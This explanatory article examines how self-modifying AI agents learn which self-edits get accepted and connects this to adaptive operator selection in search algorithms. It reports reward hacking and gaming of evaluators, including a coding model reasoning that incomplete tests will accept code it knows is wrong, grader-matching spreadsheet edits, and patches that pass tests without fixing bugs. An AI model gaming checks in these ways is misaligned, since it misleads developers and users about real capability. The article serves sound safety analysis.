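# Risks of agents learning which self-modifications tend to get accepted

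## The self-modification loop and the question of learned preferences

A self-modifying AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that proposes changes to its own code, written instructions, memory, tools or model weights. An evaluation then determines which changes are kept. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a model and a harness, which is the code that controls the prompts, memory and tools around the model. It defines self-improvement as a lasting change to either part that results from the agent's own activity.

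Many of these agents also keep a record of their earlier proposals and the outcomes. An agent that learns from this record will propose more of the kinds of changes that get accepted. This makes it better at improving itself if the evaluation tracks real improvement, but if the evaluation has gaps, the agent may instead become better at getting changes accepted. Its score rises in both cases, so the two can be hard to tell apart for a long time.

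### The loop on one example

Take a coding agent that works from a page of written instructions and may rewrite that page. Its developers have 40 programming tasks with automatic tests, and the agent currently solves 24 of them. One turn of the loop has five steps:

1. Propose a change. The agent reads the logs of its failed tasks and drafts a new line: "If a command fails, run it once more before giving up."
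2. Run the changed agent. A copy with the new line attempts all 40 tasks.
3. Score it. The copy solves 26.
4. Accept or reject. Since 26 is more than 24, the new page replaces the old one.
5. Record the outcome. The system stores the change, the score and the verdict, and the next proposal starts from there.

The new line is an edit. Its edit type is "add a retry step", which includes similar edits that are worded differently or made in other places. The proposer drafts edits, and here it is the agent itself. The evaluator produces the score. In this example it is the 40 tasks and their tests, but in others it is a person or a second model acting as judge. The gate is the rule for accepting or rejecting an edit based on the score, which here is "accept if the score rose".

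The developers want an agent that programs better for its users. An edit's true gain is the change it makes in how well the agent programs for them. Nobody observes true gain directly, so the developers use the score on these 40 tasks as a proxy. A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts an edit whose true gain is zero or negative.

Suppose that six of the agent's ten proposed retry steps have passed, but only one of its ten proposed rewrites of its planning procedure has. An agent that uses these counts will propose more retry steps. This learned tendency to propose some types of edits more often than others is the agent's edit prior.

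*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system very close to this example. One model works through tasks with an instruction document in its prompt, while an optimizer model, which can be a copy of the first, proposes small additions, deletions and replacements to the document. The gate accepts an edit only if the score on a separate set of tasks strictly rises. Between passes through the training tasks, the optimizer also writes a short note, called a meta skill, on which kinds of edit helped, which ones the gate rejected and which failures persisted. This note is an edit prior in plain English, and the system puts it at the head of later editing prompts.

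An edit prior can also be stored in a model's weights, where nobody can read it. The system in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a document before and after each candidate edit and trains the editing model on the results.

### From proof to test

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a famous design that relies on formal proof instead of test scores. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite yields higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. That guarantee depends on the axioms its programmers supply. The machine must also forgo every improvement it cannot prove beneficial, which could be most of them when time and memory are limited.

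Earlier systems had used trial and error. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, generated and tested its own problem-solving heuristics, but as Ren and colleagues recount, its success depended heavily on a human user who pruned the unproductive ones. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm automated the pruning. It periodically checked the learner's self-modifications and undid those that had not been followed by a lasting acceleration of reward.

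Current systems have gone back to testing. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up proof because nobody can prove in practice that, say, an extra search tool will help an agent built on a language model. Their coding agents rewrite their own code, and benchmark scores influence which agents produce successors. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher score on coding benchmarks means better coding, and hence a better ability to self-modify. Replacing proof with testing made self-modification workable, but judging whether a change is an improvement now depends on the evaluator instead of the axioms.

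### Selection, learning and reasoning about the evaluator

A self-modification loop's score can rise, or the loop can fill up with useless edits, even if the agent has learned nothing. If the proposer always drew its edits from the same distribution, the score would still rise, because the gate keeps the edits that happened to do well.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this idea on the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the main run was simulated with edits whose average effect was zero, the median best score was 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. The simulation took its settings from the same logs, so it shows that selection would have been enough to produce the real score, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The paper also examined 145 edits, each made in response to one randomly drawn failure. Twelve of them repaired that failure,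 compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice of failure made no difference.

Selection alone can also let bad edits accumulate. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) ran a loop with prompt edits, 40 reused arithmetic problems and the usual gate, which kept any edit that raised the score. On 120 fresh problems, 30 to 42 percent of the accepted edits brought no gain or made performance worse. Each run accepted only about three edits, so the percentages are rough, but the gate was clearly at fault, because a stricter one given the same kind of proposals accepted only the one real improvement. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also kept SkillOpt's proposer and replaced only its gate. On one benchmark of office documents, edits accepted by the original gate broke 42.8 percent of the items that the agent could already solve, and the new gate reduced this to zero.

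Learning by the proposer, the subject here, is a different process in which the evaluator's verdicts change what the agent proposes next. The agent can learn this way without understanding the evaluator. It does not even need a language model, since a table of how often each type of edit was tried and accepted would be enough.

An agent can go further and reason about what the evaluator wants. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes and tracked what they learned. The models became able to predict what the tests would accept before they began sustained cheating. Late in training, one model acknowledged in its reasoning that its code did not solve the problem, then wrote, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." Beigi and colleagues stress that the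 same ability can also help a model satisfy both the tests and the task. Their models wrote programs rather than edits to themselves, so the result applies to self-modifying agents only by analogy.

The three processes feed one another. The proposer learns from the modifications the gate accepts, including those it accepts wrongly. This learning is strongest when the agent reasons explicitly about the evaluator. A proposer that only counts past acceptances can favour only the types of modification that have already passed, but an agent that understands the tests can target a gap in them that it has never tried.

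### Goodhart's law and what learning adds to it

Goodhart's law describes the trouble with optimising a proxy for a goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and its spread to Marilyn Strathern. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with harm becoming more likely if very large discrepancies are not too rare.

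In an AI system, this takes the form of reward hacking, where the system raises a measured score without making the improvement its designers meant the score to track. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes several mechanisms under the term, such as exploiting a learned reward model, passing only the visible test cases, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across the set of all stochastic policies (rules that choose actions with some randomness), an imperfect proxy meets this condition only when one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless. This result shows that reward hacking can happen, but how often it does varies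 a lot by model. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer generations have since replaced all of these models.

A self-modification loop can run without the proposer learning which edits tend to be accepted. In that case, the harm from a wrongly accepted edit is limited to what that edit does. If the proposer does learn, the accepted edit also becomes a training example, so the next batch of proposals contains more edits of the type the gate wrongly accepted.

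In SkillOpt's spreadsheet run, one accepted edit instructs the agent to write computed static values, even where the request mentions formulas such as INDEX/MATCH. This is correct for the benchmark, whose grader reads cell values, and the finished instruction document raised the score on unseen test tasks from 40.4 to 78.9. But a user who wanted a working formula would get a number that goes stale when the data change. Suppose the meta skill then gained a note that rules about matching the output to the checker tend to succeed (a hypothetical step, which Yang and colleagues do not report). Later edits would extend the habit to other requests, and deleting the original rule would leave the note in place. Developers ship the instruction document without the note, so an auditor who read only that document would miss it.

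Gate errors that favour some edit types cause drift, a shift of the edit prior towards types that pass often but bring little or negative true gain. The gate may favour a type because the tests omit what that type breaks, or because the type's scores vary widely and so produce more lucky passes. Errors that fall equally on all edit types slow the proposer's learning without biasing it towards any of them.

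### The case for letting agents learn

Good engineers also improve by learning which changes work. Someone who has spent years on a codebase no longer suggests most of the things a newcomer would try. She learned that judgement from code reviews, failing tests and outages, all of which are imperfect evaluators. An agent without any such memory keeps repeating the same failed experiments, and each repeat requires a full evaluation.

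There is decent evidence that the memory helps. The most useful experiments remove the record but keep the gate, which answers He's objection that selection alone may explain a rising score. When Yang and colleagues removed the meta skill from SkillOpt, test scores fell by 2.0 points on question answering, 1.8 on spreadsheets and 3.2 on mathematics. These differences are small, and on question answering, removing a second component as well recovered more than half of the loss, which suggests that a point or so is noise. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports a similar effect. Without the records of earlier self-improvement episodes, mean success on a software repair benchmark dropped by 2.1 points with one underlying model and 2.9 with another.

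*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia et al., 2026) reports a more careful test. Its system groups past edits by the problem they addressed and stores each edit's reason, predicted outcome and observed outcome. Both the proposer and the model that selects among candidates read the whole record. In ten pairs of coding runs, each pair starting from the same evolved harness, the run with the record finished with the higher score nine times, by 2.36 points on average (p = 0.003).

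*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) gives the agent a component that forecasts how a draft edit will affect each task. If it forecasts poor results, the agent can revise the draft once before the evaluation. The component improves by comparing its past forecasts with the actual results. On 166 coding tasks not used in the search, the median gain over the starting agent was 13.25 percentage points with forecasts and 5.42 without. Some of that advantage comes from extra computation. The lead in average performance over a whole run was 46 percent at an equal number of generations, but about 11 percent at equal token cost.

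These results only partly address the worry about drift. Testing on fresh tasks rules out memorisation of the old ones, but the agents may still have learned habits that suit the grader, since the same kind of grader usually marks both. Transfer between benchmarks is better evidence, because a trick that works on one grader should help little on another unless the two share a weakness. In all six settings that Yu and colleagues tested, carrying their record over to a different benchmark beat carrying over the harness alone, by 2.43 to 4.35 points, though they ran each condition only once. Xie and colleagues took a forecasting component that had developed on paper review and robotics and applied it to the grading of mathematical proofs, where it did better than a new one. So at least part of what these systems learn seems to be about edits, and not just about the peculiarities of one test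 suite.

The record's contents also matter. Yu and colleagues tested a reduced record that kept the diagnosed problems but dropped the edits and their outcomes. Its results ranged from 1.82 points worse to 2.40 points better than having no record.

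## How search algorithms learn which operators to apply

Optimisation researchers faced a simpler version of this problem decades before language models existed. A search algorithm improves a candidate solution through many small changes. It usually has several operators for making them, each a rule that turns one candidate solution into another. The algorithm can track how well each operator has done and use the better ones more often, much as the coding agent with the instruction page might come to prefer retry steps. The learning rule is only a line or two of arithmetic, so researchers can calculate what it will do and sometimes prove it.

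### From choosing an algorithm to choosing an operator

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem. No algorithm is best on every problem, so Rice asked how to pick one for a given problem. His formulation has four parts: a set of problems, measurable features of each problem, a set of algorithms, and a measure of performance. The goal is to find the mapping from features to algorithms that gives the best performance. For delivery routes, the features might be the number of stops and how tightly they cluster. A good mapping might send small problems to an exact solver and large ones to a fast approximate method.

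In its basic form, this choice happens once, before the run starts. A selection hyper-heuristic instead picks an operator from a fixed list at every step of the run. It has two parts, one that picks the operator and one that decides whether to keep the result.

For example, a van might visit four stops at the corners of a rectangle 4 km long and 3 km wide, labelled A, B, C and D in order around the edge. Its current route, A–C–B–D–A, is 16 km long because it crosses the rectangle diagonally twice. The hyper-heuristic can apply either reversal (known as 2-opt), which reverses the order of a stretch of the route, or swap, which exchanges two stops. Reversing the stretch C–B gives A–B–C–D–A, which is 14 km. Swapping B and D gives A–C–D–B–A, which is 18 km. Under the rule "keep the new route if it is shorter", the hyper-heuristic would accept the reversal and reject the swap.

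That acceptance rule is a gate in the sense used for agents, and a strict gate isn't always best. Sometimes no single operator can shorten a route even though a much shorter one exists, and the search must accept longer routes before it can reach it. *Speeding Up Hyper-Heuristics With Markov-Chain Operator Selection* (Bendahi, Doerr and colleagues, 2025) studies a benchmark in which the search must cross a valley of width m on strings of n bits. An earlier hyper-heuristic, which occasionally accepted any move, needs at least on the order of n^(2m−1) steps. The paper proves that alternating between phases that accept only improvements and phases that accept only worsenings reduces this to order n³ log n, whatever the width.

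In *Landscape-Aware Bandit Hyper-Heuristics for Online Operator Selection in UAV Inspection Routing*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found that accepting some worse tours while planning routes for inspection drones led to a worse final tour. The starting tours were already good, and worsening moves tended to break them up.

### The arithmetic of the learning step

The hyper-heuristic keeps an estimate q for each operator of how much reward it brings. After using an operator and receiving reward r, it updates that operator's estimate:

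q ← q + α(r − q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the latest reward, so the influence of each past reward halves every time the operator is used again. Giving recent rewards more weight suits a search in which the operators' usefulness changes during the run. If their usefulness stays constant, a plain average of all past rewards is more accurate.

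The next step turns the estimates into choices. Probability matching gives each of K operators a share in proportion to its estimate, on top of a minimum probability p_min that keeps every operator in use:

p_i = p_min + (1 − K·p_min) · q_i / (q_1 + … + q_K)

Thierens, in *An Adaptive Pursuit Strategy for Allocating Operator Probabilities* (2005), proposed a greedier rule. Adaptive pursuit looks up which operator currently has the highest estimate, moves that operator's probability towards the maximum p_max = 1 − (K − 1)·p_min, and moves all the others towards the minimum:

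best operator: p ← p + β(p_max − p)

every other operator: p ← p + β(p_min − p)

Thierens illustrates the difference with two operators, here called reversal and swap, with fixed rewards of 10 and 9 and a minimum probability of 0.1. Suppose both estimates start at 1, α and β are both 0.5, and reversal is drawn first. Its estimate rises to 1 + 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 5.5. Matching then gives reversal a probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 5.5/6.5 = 0.78, and pursuit gives it 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.70.

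| Turn | Operator used | Reward | q of reversal | q of swap | Probability of reversal, matching | Probability of reversal, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Reversal | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Swap | 9 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Reversal | 10 | 7.75 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Long run | Both | 10 or 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Probability matching eventually selects the better operator with probability 0.52, because that operator's estimated reward of 10 is only slightly more than half the total of 19. Adaptive pursuit eventually selects it with the maximum allowed probability, 0.90, because it uses only the ranking of the estimates, regardless of how large the lead is.

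The same property makes pursuit more sensitive to errors in the reward. Suppose a flaw in the scoring added 2 points to every reward for swap, raising it from 9 to 11. Swap's long-run share would rise from 0.48 to 0.52 under matching, but from 0.10 to 0.90 under pursuit. Similarly, a small bias in the evaluator could mislead an agent that always favours its best-scoring edit type. The bias would have little effect on an agent that proposes edit types in proportion to past reward, but that agent would also make little use of real differences between them.

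Pursuit can also favor the worse operator by chance. If the first several draws all select swap, swap's estimate approaches 9 while reversal's stays at 1. Reversal then needs four uses to overtake swap, as its estimate rises to 5.5, 7.75, 8.88 and 9.44. At the minimum probability of 0.1, four uses take about forty turns on average. With a minimum of zero, pursuit could favor swap permanently.

When the rewards do reflect usefulness, it helps to concentrate on the operator with the highest estimated reward. Thierens also tested five operators with average rewards from 1 to 5 and reassigned the rewards at random every 200 steps. Choosing at random gives an average reward of 3 per step. Matching averaged at most 3.33 and pursuit up to 3.96, close to the limit of 4 set by the minimum probability of choosing each operator.

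A third approach, upper-confidence-bound selection, replaces the random draw with a bonus for uncertainty. At each step it picks the operator with the highest value of

q + C·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the algorithm has used this operator, N is the total number of uses of all operators, and the constant C sets how much exploration to do. Suppose reversal has an average reward of 0.30 over 90 uses, swap has 0.20 over 10 uses, and C is 1. Reversal scores 0.30 + 0.23 = 0.53, and swap scores 0.20 + 0.68 = 0.88, so swap gets the next turn. If the averages stay where they are, swap keeps getting turns until it has had 45 uses, and then reversal takes over again. An operator with a poor start therefore gets a fair number of further chances, and the rule grants fewer of them as the evidence comes in.

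This rule reacts slowly to change. Fialho, da Costa and colleagues (2008), in *Extreme Value Based Adaptive Operator Selection*, point out that when the best operator becomes less effective late in a run, its long history of good rewards keeps its average high. They use a variant that applies a statistical test to the incoming rewards and restarts the learning when the test detects a shift.

### What the reward measures

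All of these rules take the reward r as given. The credit assignment rule determines r, and different credit assignment rules can rank the same two operators in opposite orders.

The simplest rule sets r to 1 if the gate accepts the result and to 0 otherwise, which makes q a running estimate of the operator's acceptance rate. Another common rule sets r to the size of the improvement. For example, an operator called "polish" might gain 1 point every time, while one called "overhaul" gains 100 points once in 50 tries and nothing otherwise. Their acceptance rates are 100 percent and 2 percent, so a learner that counts acceptances will strongly favor polish, even though overhaul averages 2 points per try and polish averages 1.

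Rewarding the average improvement eventually ranks the operators correctly, but it may be slow. After ten tries there is an 82 percent chance that overhaul has produced nothing, in which case its average is zero and it gets few further tries. Fialho and colleagues make this argument for rewarding an operator with the largest improvement among its last W uses. With W = 50, one success by overhaul keeps its reward at 100 for its next 50 uses. This doesn't help before the first success, so the minimum probability is still needed to make sure overhaul keeps being tried until then.

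They tested the idea on a standard toy problem, turning 10,000 zeros into ones, with operators that flip different numbers of bits. In one version the algorithm made 50 offspring per generation and chose between two operators. With adaptive pursuit and a memory of 50 uses, it needed 6,619 generations on average. With a memory of only the latest use it needed 7,882, which was worse than the 7,329 of a fixed half-and-half mixture. When the algorithm made a single offspring per generation, the memory made no difference. The lead over the best fixed strategy was not statistically significant in pairwise tests. The maximum reward was also compared with the latest reward, not with an average, so the results are better evidence for remembering past rewards than for using their maximum.

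Rewarding the maximum also relies on exact scores. A measured saving of 100 km on a route is real, but part of a jump in an agent's benchmark score may be luck, and the largest of 50 noisy scores is likely to be among the luckiest.

Improvements usually come more easily at the start of a run, so an operator that happens to be used early looks better than it is unless the algorithm adjusts rewards for timing. To correct for this, Cao and Tang (2018), in *A Reinforcement Learning Hyper-Heuristic in Multi-Objective Single Point Search*, multiply each reward by a factor that rises from 1 at the start of the run to about 2.7 at the end.

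An operator can also matter because of what it makes possible later. In *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006) therefore assign credit to the operator uses that produced the ancestors of each solution that survives selection, 0.5 for the nearest ancestor, 0.25 for the next, and so on for six generations. They also guard against what they call genetic hitchhiking, in which an important change spreads through a population and carries along everything that came before it in the same lineage, whether or not it contributed. To prevent this from earning credit, they give none to an ancestor that connects to the present population through only one offspring.

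Whitacre and colleagues compared lineage credit with direct credit, which gives an operator 1 if its offspring survives selection and 0 if it does not, almost exactly a record of whether a change was accepted. They ran ten operators on ten test functions and measured the statistical confidence that each design beat its rivals. Lineage credit raised that confidence by about 18 points at the end of the runs. This overstates its advantage, because half of the designs with direct credit looked for outliers among the rewards. A stream of zeros and ones has none, so those designs could not learn at all. Among the designs that averaged their rewards, the reported interaction terms imply an advantage about a third as large.

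The learner can be rewarded for how much a move changes the solution's quality, instead of for whether the gate accepts it. In the drone system of Wei and colleagues, the reward is the change in tour length as a share of the initial tour, so an operator is penalised less for making the tour slightly longer than for making it much longer, although the gate rejects both moves. If the reward were based only on the gate's verdict, both moves would be penalised equally. Tiny gains would also be rewarded as much as huge ones, which favours small, safe changes. A related pressure shrinks self-adjusting mutation rates in evolutionary algorithms.

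### How long to wait before judging

Early hyper-heuristics often kept an operator if its most recent step succeeded and drew a new one if it failed. This rule provably gives no benefit on at least one problem.

The problem is LeadingOnes, a standard benchmark in the theory of search. A solution is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones before the first zero. One operator flips a single random bit and the other flips two. To improve the score, an operator must flip the first zero and leave the ones before it alone. The one-bit operator does this with probability 1/n throughout the run. The two-bit operator's probability is nearly 2/n at the start, when there are few leading ones to disturb, but falls below 1/n once the leading ones fill about half the string. The best plan is to flip two bits until that point and one bit afterwards.

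With 1,000 bits, even the better operator fails about 998 times in 1,000, so a rule that draws again after every failure draws again at almost every step. Doerr, Oliveto and Warwicker (2026), in *Selection Hyper-heuristics Can Automatically Adjust the Learning Period*, recount a proof by Lissovoi, Oliveto and Warwicker that several simple hyper-heuristics of this kind take about 0.549n² steps, the same as choosing an operator at random each time. The success probabilities above imply that always flipping one bit is faster than these adaptive methods, at about 0.5n² steps, and that switching operators at the ideal moment takes about 0.423n².

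Lissovoi and colleagues fixed this by giving the chosen operator a learning period of τ steps. If the operator succeeds within the period, it keeps its place and a new period begins. Otherwise, the algorithm draws an operator again. With 1,000 bits and a period of 2,000 steps, the two-bit operator goes a whole period without success about 2 percent of the time near the start of the run. The one-bit operator, which is worse at that stage, does so about 14 percent of the time, so it loses its place about seven times as often.

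The period τ must not be too long either, because the worse operator would then nearly always succeed at least once and stay in use. For k operators and n bits, the proof requires τ to grow faster than n but stay below about (n ln n)/k, which is roughly 3,450 steps for two operators and 1,000 bits. Within that range, the method matches the best possible running time for that set of operators, apart from lower-order terms.

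A user who doesn't already understand the problem has no good way to find this range, so Doerr and colleagues made the period adjust itself. In their version, an operator must achieve σ improvements within the period to stay in use. Each failure lengthens the period by some factor, and each success shortens it by a much smaller one, so σ successes cancel one failure. They prove that the algorithm uses the best operator in nearly all steps and again reaches the best possible time. In experiments, it beat the fixed-period version even when that version had its best setting.

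These are theorems about one artificial benchmark with exact scores, but the reasoning behind them is more general. When successes are rare, a single outcome gives almost no evidence about which operator is better, so the learner has to wait for several.

### How much the learning helps

The gains on practical problems are mostly small. The best evidence comes from adaptive large neighbourhood search, a popular method for routing and scheduling. At each step, a "destroy" operator removes part of the solution, such as a cluster of stops, and a "repair" operator puts the removed parts back differently. The algorithm gives each operator a weight and updates it with the same running-average formula, using the operator's average score since the last update as the reward. The routing system in *Secure and efficient routing on nodes, edges, and arcs of simple‐graphs* gives a pair of operators points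 for finding a new best solution, a new current solution, or just one that the search has not seen before.

Turkeš, Sörensen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of metaheuristics*, isolated the effect of learning by setting the learning rate to zero, which freezes the weights and leaves the rest of the algorithm intact. They identified 134 studies, judged 63 eligible, and obtained results for 25 implementations, each run with and without learning. On average, learning improved the objective by 0.14 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.22). They concluded that the added complexity is worthwhile only in some very specific situations.

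The effect also varies from problem to problem. *Data for a meta-analysis of the adaptive layer* (Turkeš, Sörensen and colleagues, 2020) lists the results for a truck-routing study with three test instances. Learning made costs 0.39 percent worse on the first, 0.16 percent worse on the second and 0.30 percent better on the third. The frozen version clearly accounts for most of the algorithm's performance, but an average improvement of 0.14 percent could still matter to a large haulage firm. If the frozen version's costs are 1 percent above the lowest possible, that improvement closes about a seventh of the gap.

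Wei and colleagues found a larger effect on their drone tours. Compared with the best tour that any method found, final tours were 2.87 percent longer with random choice among four operators, 2.70 percent longer with upper-confidence-bound selection, and 2.23 percent longer with their own controller. That controller predicts each operator's reward from features of the map and the state of the search, such as how long the search has gone without improvement. It took 1.31 seconds per run, against 0.70 for random choice. It also contains a hand-written rule that favours reversal when the search is stuck, so learning accounts for only part of the gain. When they removed one component at a time, removing the reversal operator worsened results the most, so for this problem, having the right operator available mattered more than how the controller chose among operators.

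Of these studies, the one most relevant to self-modifying agents is on automated program repair, where a search edits faulty code until it passes its tests. Hanna, Blot and Petke (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mutation Operator Selection in Automated Program Repair*, gave a repair tool four ways of learning which code edits to favour and made 30,080 repair attempts on real bugs in Java programs. They based the reward on the number of tests the edited program passed.

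The best rule used the edit with the highest average reward most of the time and a random one otherwise. On 49 bugs with three basic edits (insert, delete or replace a statement), it raised the share of attempts that ended in a patch that passed the tests from 43.9 to 47.9 percent, and the number of bugs patched from 41 to 43. With 18 types of edit and 64 bugs, the advantage disappeared, as the learner patched 51 bugs and random choice patched 52.

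Eighteen edit types seem to have been too many to learn in a short run. When Hanna and colleagues sorted them into seven groups and let the edits in each group share one estimate, the success rate on a sample of five bugs rose from 31 to 43 percent. On the 64 bugs, the grouped learner succeeded in 38.1 percent of attempts, against 35.6 percent for random choice, but it still patched only 51 bugs. It found patches more often for bugs that random choice could also patch.

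They also tried updating the estimates after every edit instead of once per generation of 40 programs. On the five-bug sample, success with three edit types fell from about 32 percent to zero, and it also fell to zero with seven groups and with 18 types. This fits the theory on learning periods, but a drop all the way to zero is suspicious. The rule still chose at random a fifth of the time, so it should have fixed an easy bug occasionally. A fault in the implementation may be partly responsible.

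A patch can also pass the tests without fixing the bug. Hanna and colleagues ran both methods on 289 further bugs that the original tool had never patched. The learner produced 80 test-passing patches and random choice produced 93. When they inspected the patches by hand, none of the learner's were correct, and two of those from random choice were, both for the same bug. Results were better on the 64 easier bugs. There, 34 percent of the learner's patches passed every test in a separate set that the search had not used, compared with 24 and 14 percent in the original tool's published results, although average quality was about the same. Learning did not clearly make patches worse, and it helped the search produce test-passing code, but it did not noticeably increase the number of bugs fixed.

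Hanna and colleagues suggest three reasons: the runs were too short for the learning to take effect, the number of passed tests is too coarse a signal, and the type of an edit may carry too little information. The last seems especially plausible, because even if inserting a statement often helps, the search must still find which statement to insert and where.

### Where the comparison with agents holds and where it breaks

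An agent with a record of its edits works much like a hyper-heuristic. Edit types correspond to operators, and the edit prior corresponds to the probabilities p. The agent also needs enough evidence to compare edit types. In the earlier example, retry steps passed six times out of ten and planning rewrites once out of ten. About ten tries of each type are enough to reliably detect a difference that large. If the true acceptance rates were 12 and 8 percent, a conventional test would need close to 900 tries of each. The prompt-editing runs in *PACE* accepted about three edits each, so an agent can learn very little about small differences within one such run.

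One response is to carry the record from one run to the next, as Yu and colleagues do for agents. Aydin, Durgut and Rakib (2024) apply the same idea to operator selection in *Adaptive Operator Selection Utilising Generalised Experience*. They describe the state of a search using features that do not depend on the size of the problem, so that a learner trained on one problem can choose operators for others.

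The comparison is weaker where it depends on a fixed list of operators. A hyper-heuristic chooses from such a list, and the minimum probability guarantees that each operator keeps getting tried. An agent invents its edits, so its list has no end, and no fixed minimum can cover all of it. A minimum of 0.05, for example, allows at most 20 operators. It is also unclear what counts as one edit type. "Retry once" and "retry after a pause" could share an estimate or have separate ones, and the grouping experiment in program repair suggests that this choice can matter as much as the learning rule.

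A language model also generalises, so a rejected edit can make it less likely to propose others that merely resemble it. This speeds up learning but makes a wrong verdict more damaging. The swap operator does the same thing at every step, whereas a self-modifying agent may rewrite the component that drafts its edits. Its recorded success rates then apply to the old version of that component.

The most important difference is the objective. A route's length is found by simple addition, and the van's owner wants a shorter route. If a hyper-heuristic learns that reversal shortens routes, then reversal is useful and needs no further check. Searches have exploited errors in the solvers that score them, but the objective itself is usually sound. An agent's benchmark, however, is only a proxy for what its users need, and the update rule gives a point gained through a gap in the tests the same weight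 as a point gained through better code. Program repair already has this problem, even with a fixed list of edits, as shown by the 80 patches that passed their tests but fixed nothing.

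## Where self-modifying agents keep what they learn about edits

A hyper-heuristic stores everything it has learned as one number per operator, which anyone can read or reset. Systems that use language models to draft edits keep the results of earlier edits in a collection of past agents, a tally for each language model, written notes, the agent's own editing code, or model weights.

How much a single verdict influences later edits depends on where the system stores the result. Suppose the gate accepts a retry step that does nothing for users. If the system only keeps the new agent as a possible starting point, edits that start from it will inherit the retry step but won't necessarily add another. If the system records that retry steps work, a model that reads the note will probably draft more of them. If it trains the model on the accepted edit, the model will tend to draft retry steps even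 without a note.

### An archive of past agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that has a tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. The weights of its language model never change. In each iteration, a selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then describes one general improvement. The parent implements it in a copy of its own code. The copy attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, up to 50 more. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, the top performers attempt another 140.

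The gate is loose. Any copy that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The score matters later, when the rule picks parents. Zhang and colleagues give an agent with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. If neither has children, an agent that solves half its tasks has 10.5 times the weight of one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, the two weights are about equal. The second factor therefore works much like the uncertainty bonus in upper-confidence-bound selection, because it steers the search back to agents it has rarely tried.

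Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on the SWE-bench benchmark, which consists of real bug reports from Python projects, and 80 on the Polyglot benchmark, which has programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
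| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Three runs of the full system on the subset averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps in the table are probably not due to chance. The accepted edits also helped with other language models, but unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent and the starting agent scored 19.0. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini, the final agent beat the starting agent by just over one point with either of two Claude models.

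None of this shows that the system learned an edit prior. The diagnosing model sees the parent's code, the failed attempt and even the benchmark's private tests, but not the earlier proposals or their scores. The archive can influence its suggestions only through the parent's code and failures. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made every edit. This suggests that later agents were better at carrying out edits, which is different from preferring certain types. An analysis by He of the same system's logs, which found that edits with no average benefit could produce the same best score, also gives no sign of a learned preference. A run has only 80 edits and costs about $22,000 on SWE-bench, so even a perfect tally of edit types could have revealed only large differences.

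### A tally of which model drafts the best edits

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that improves programs for problems such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Several language models can draft edits, and the system learns which of them to use based on which edits are accepted. The system doesn't modify itself, but a self-modifying agent could learn in the same way.

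It does this with the upper-confidence-bound rule, treating each model as an operator. The reward for a draft is

r = e^max(new score − baseline, 0) − 1

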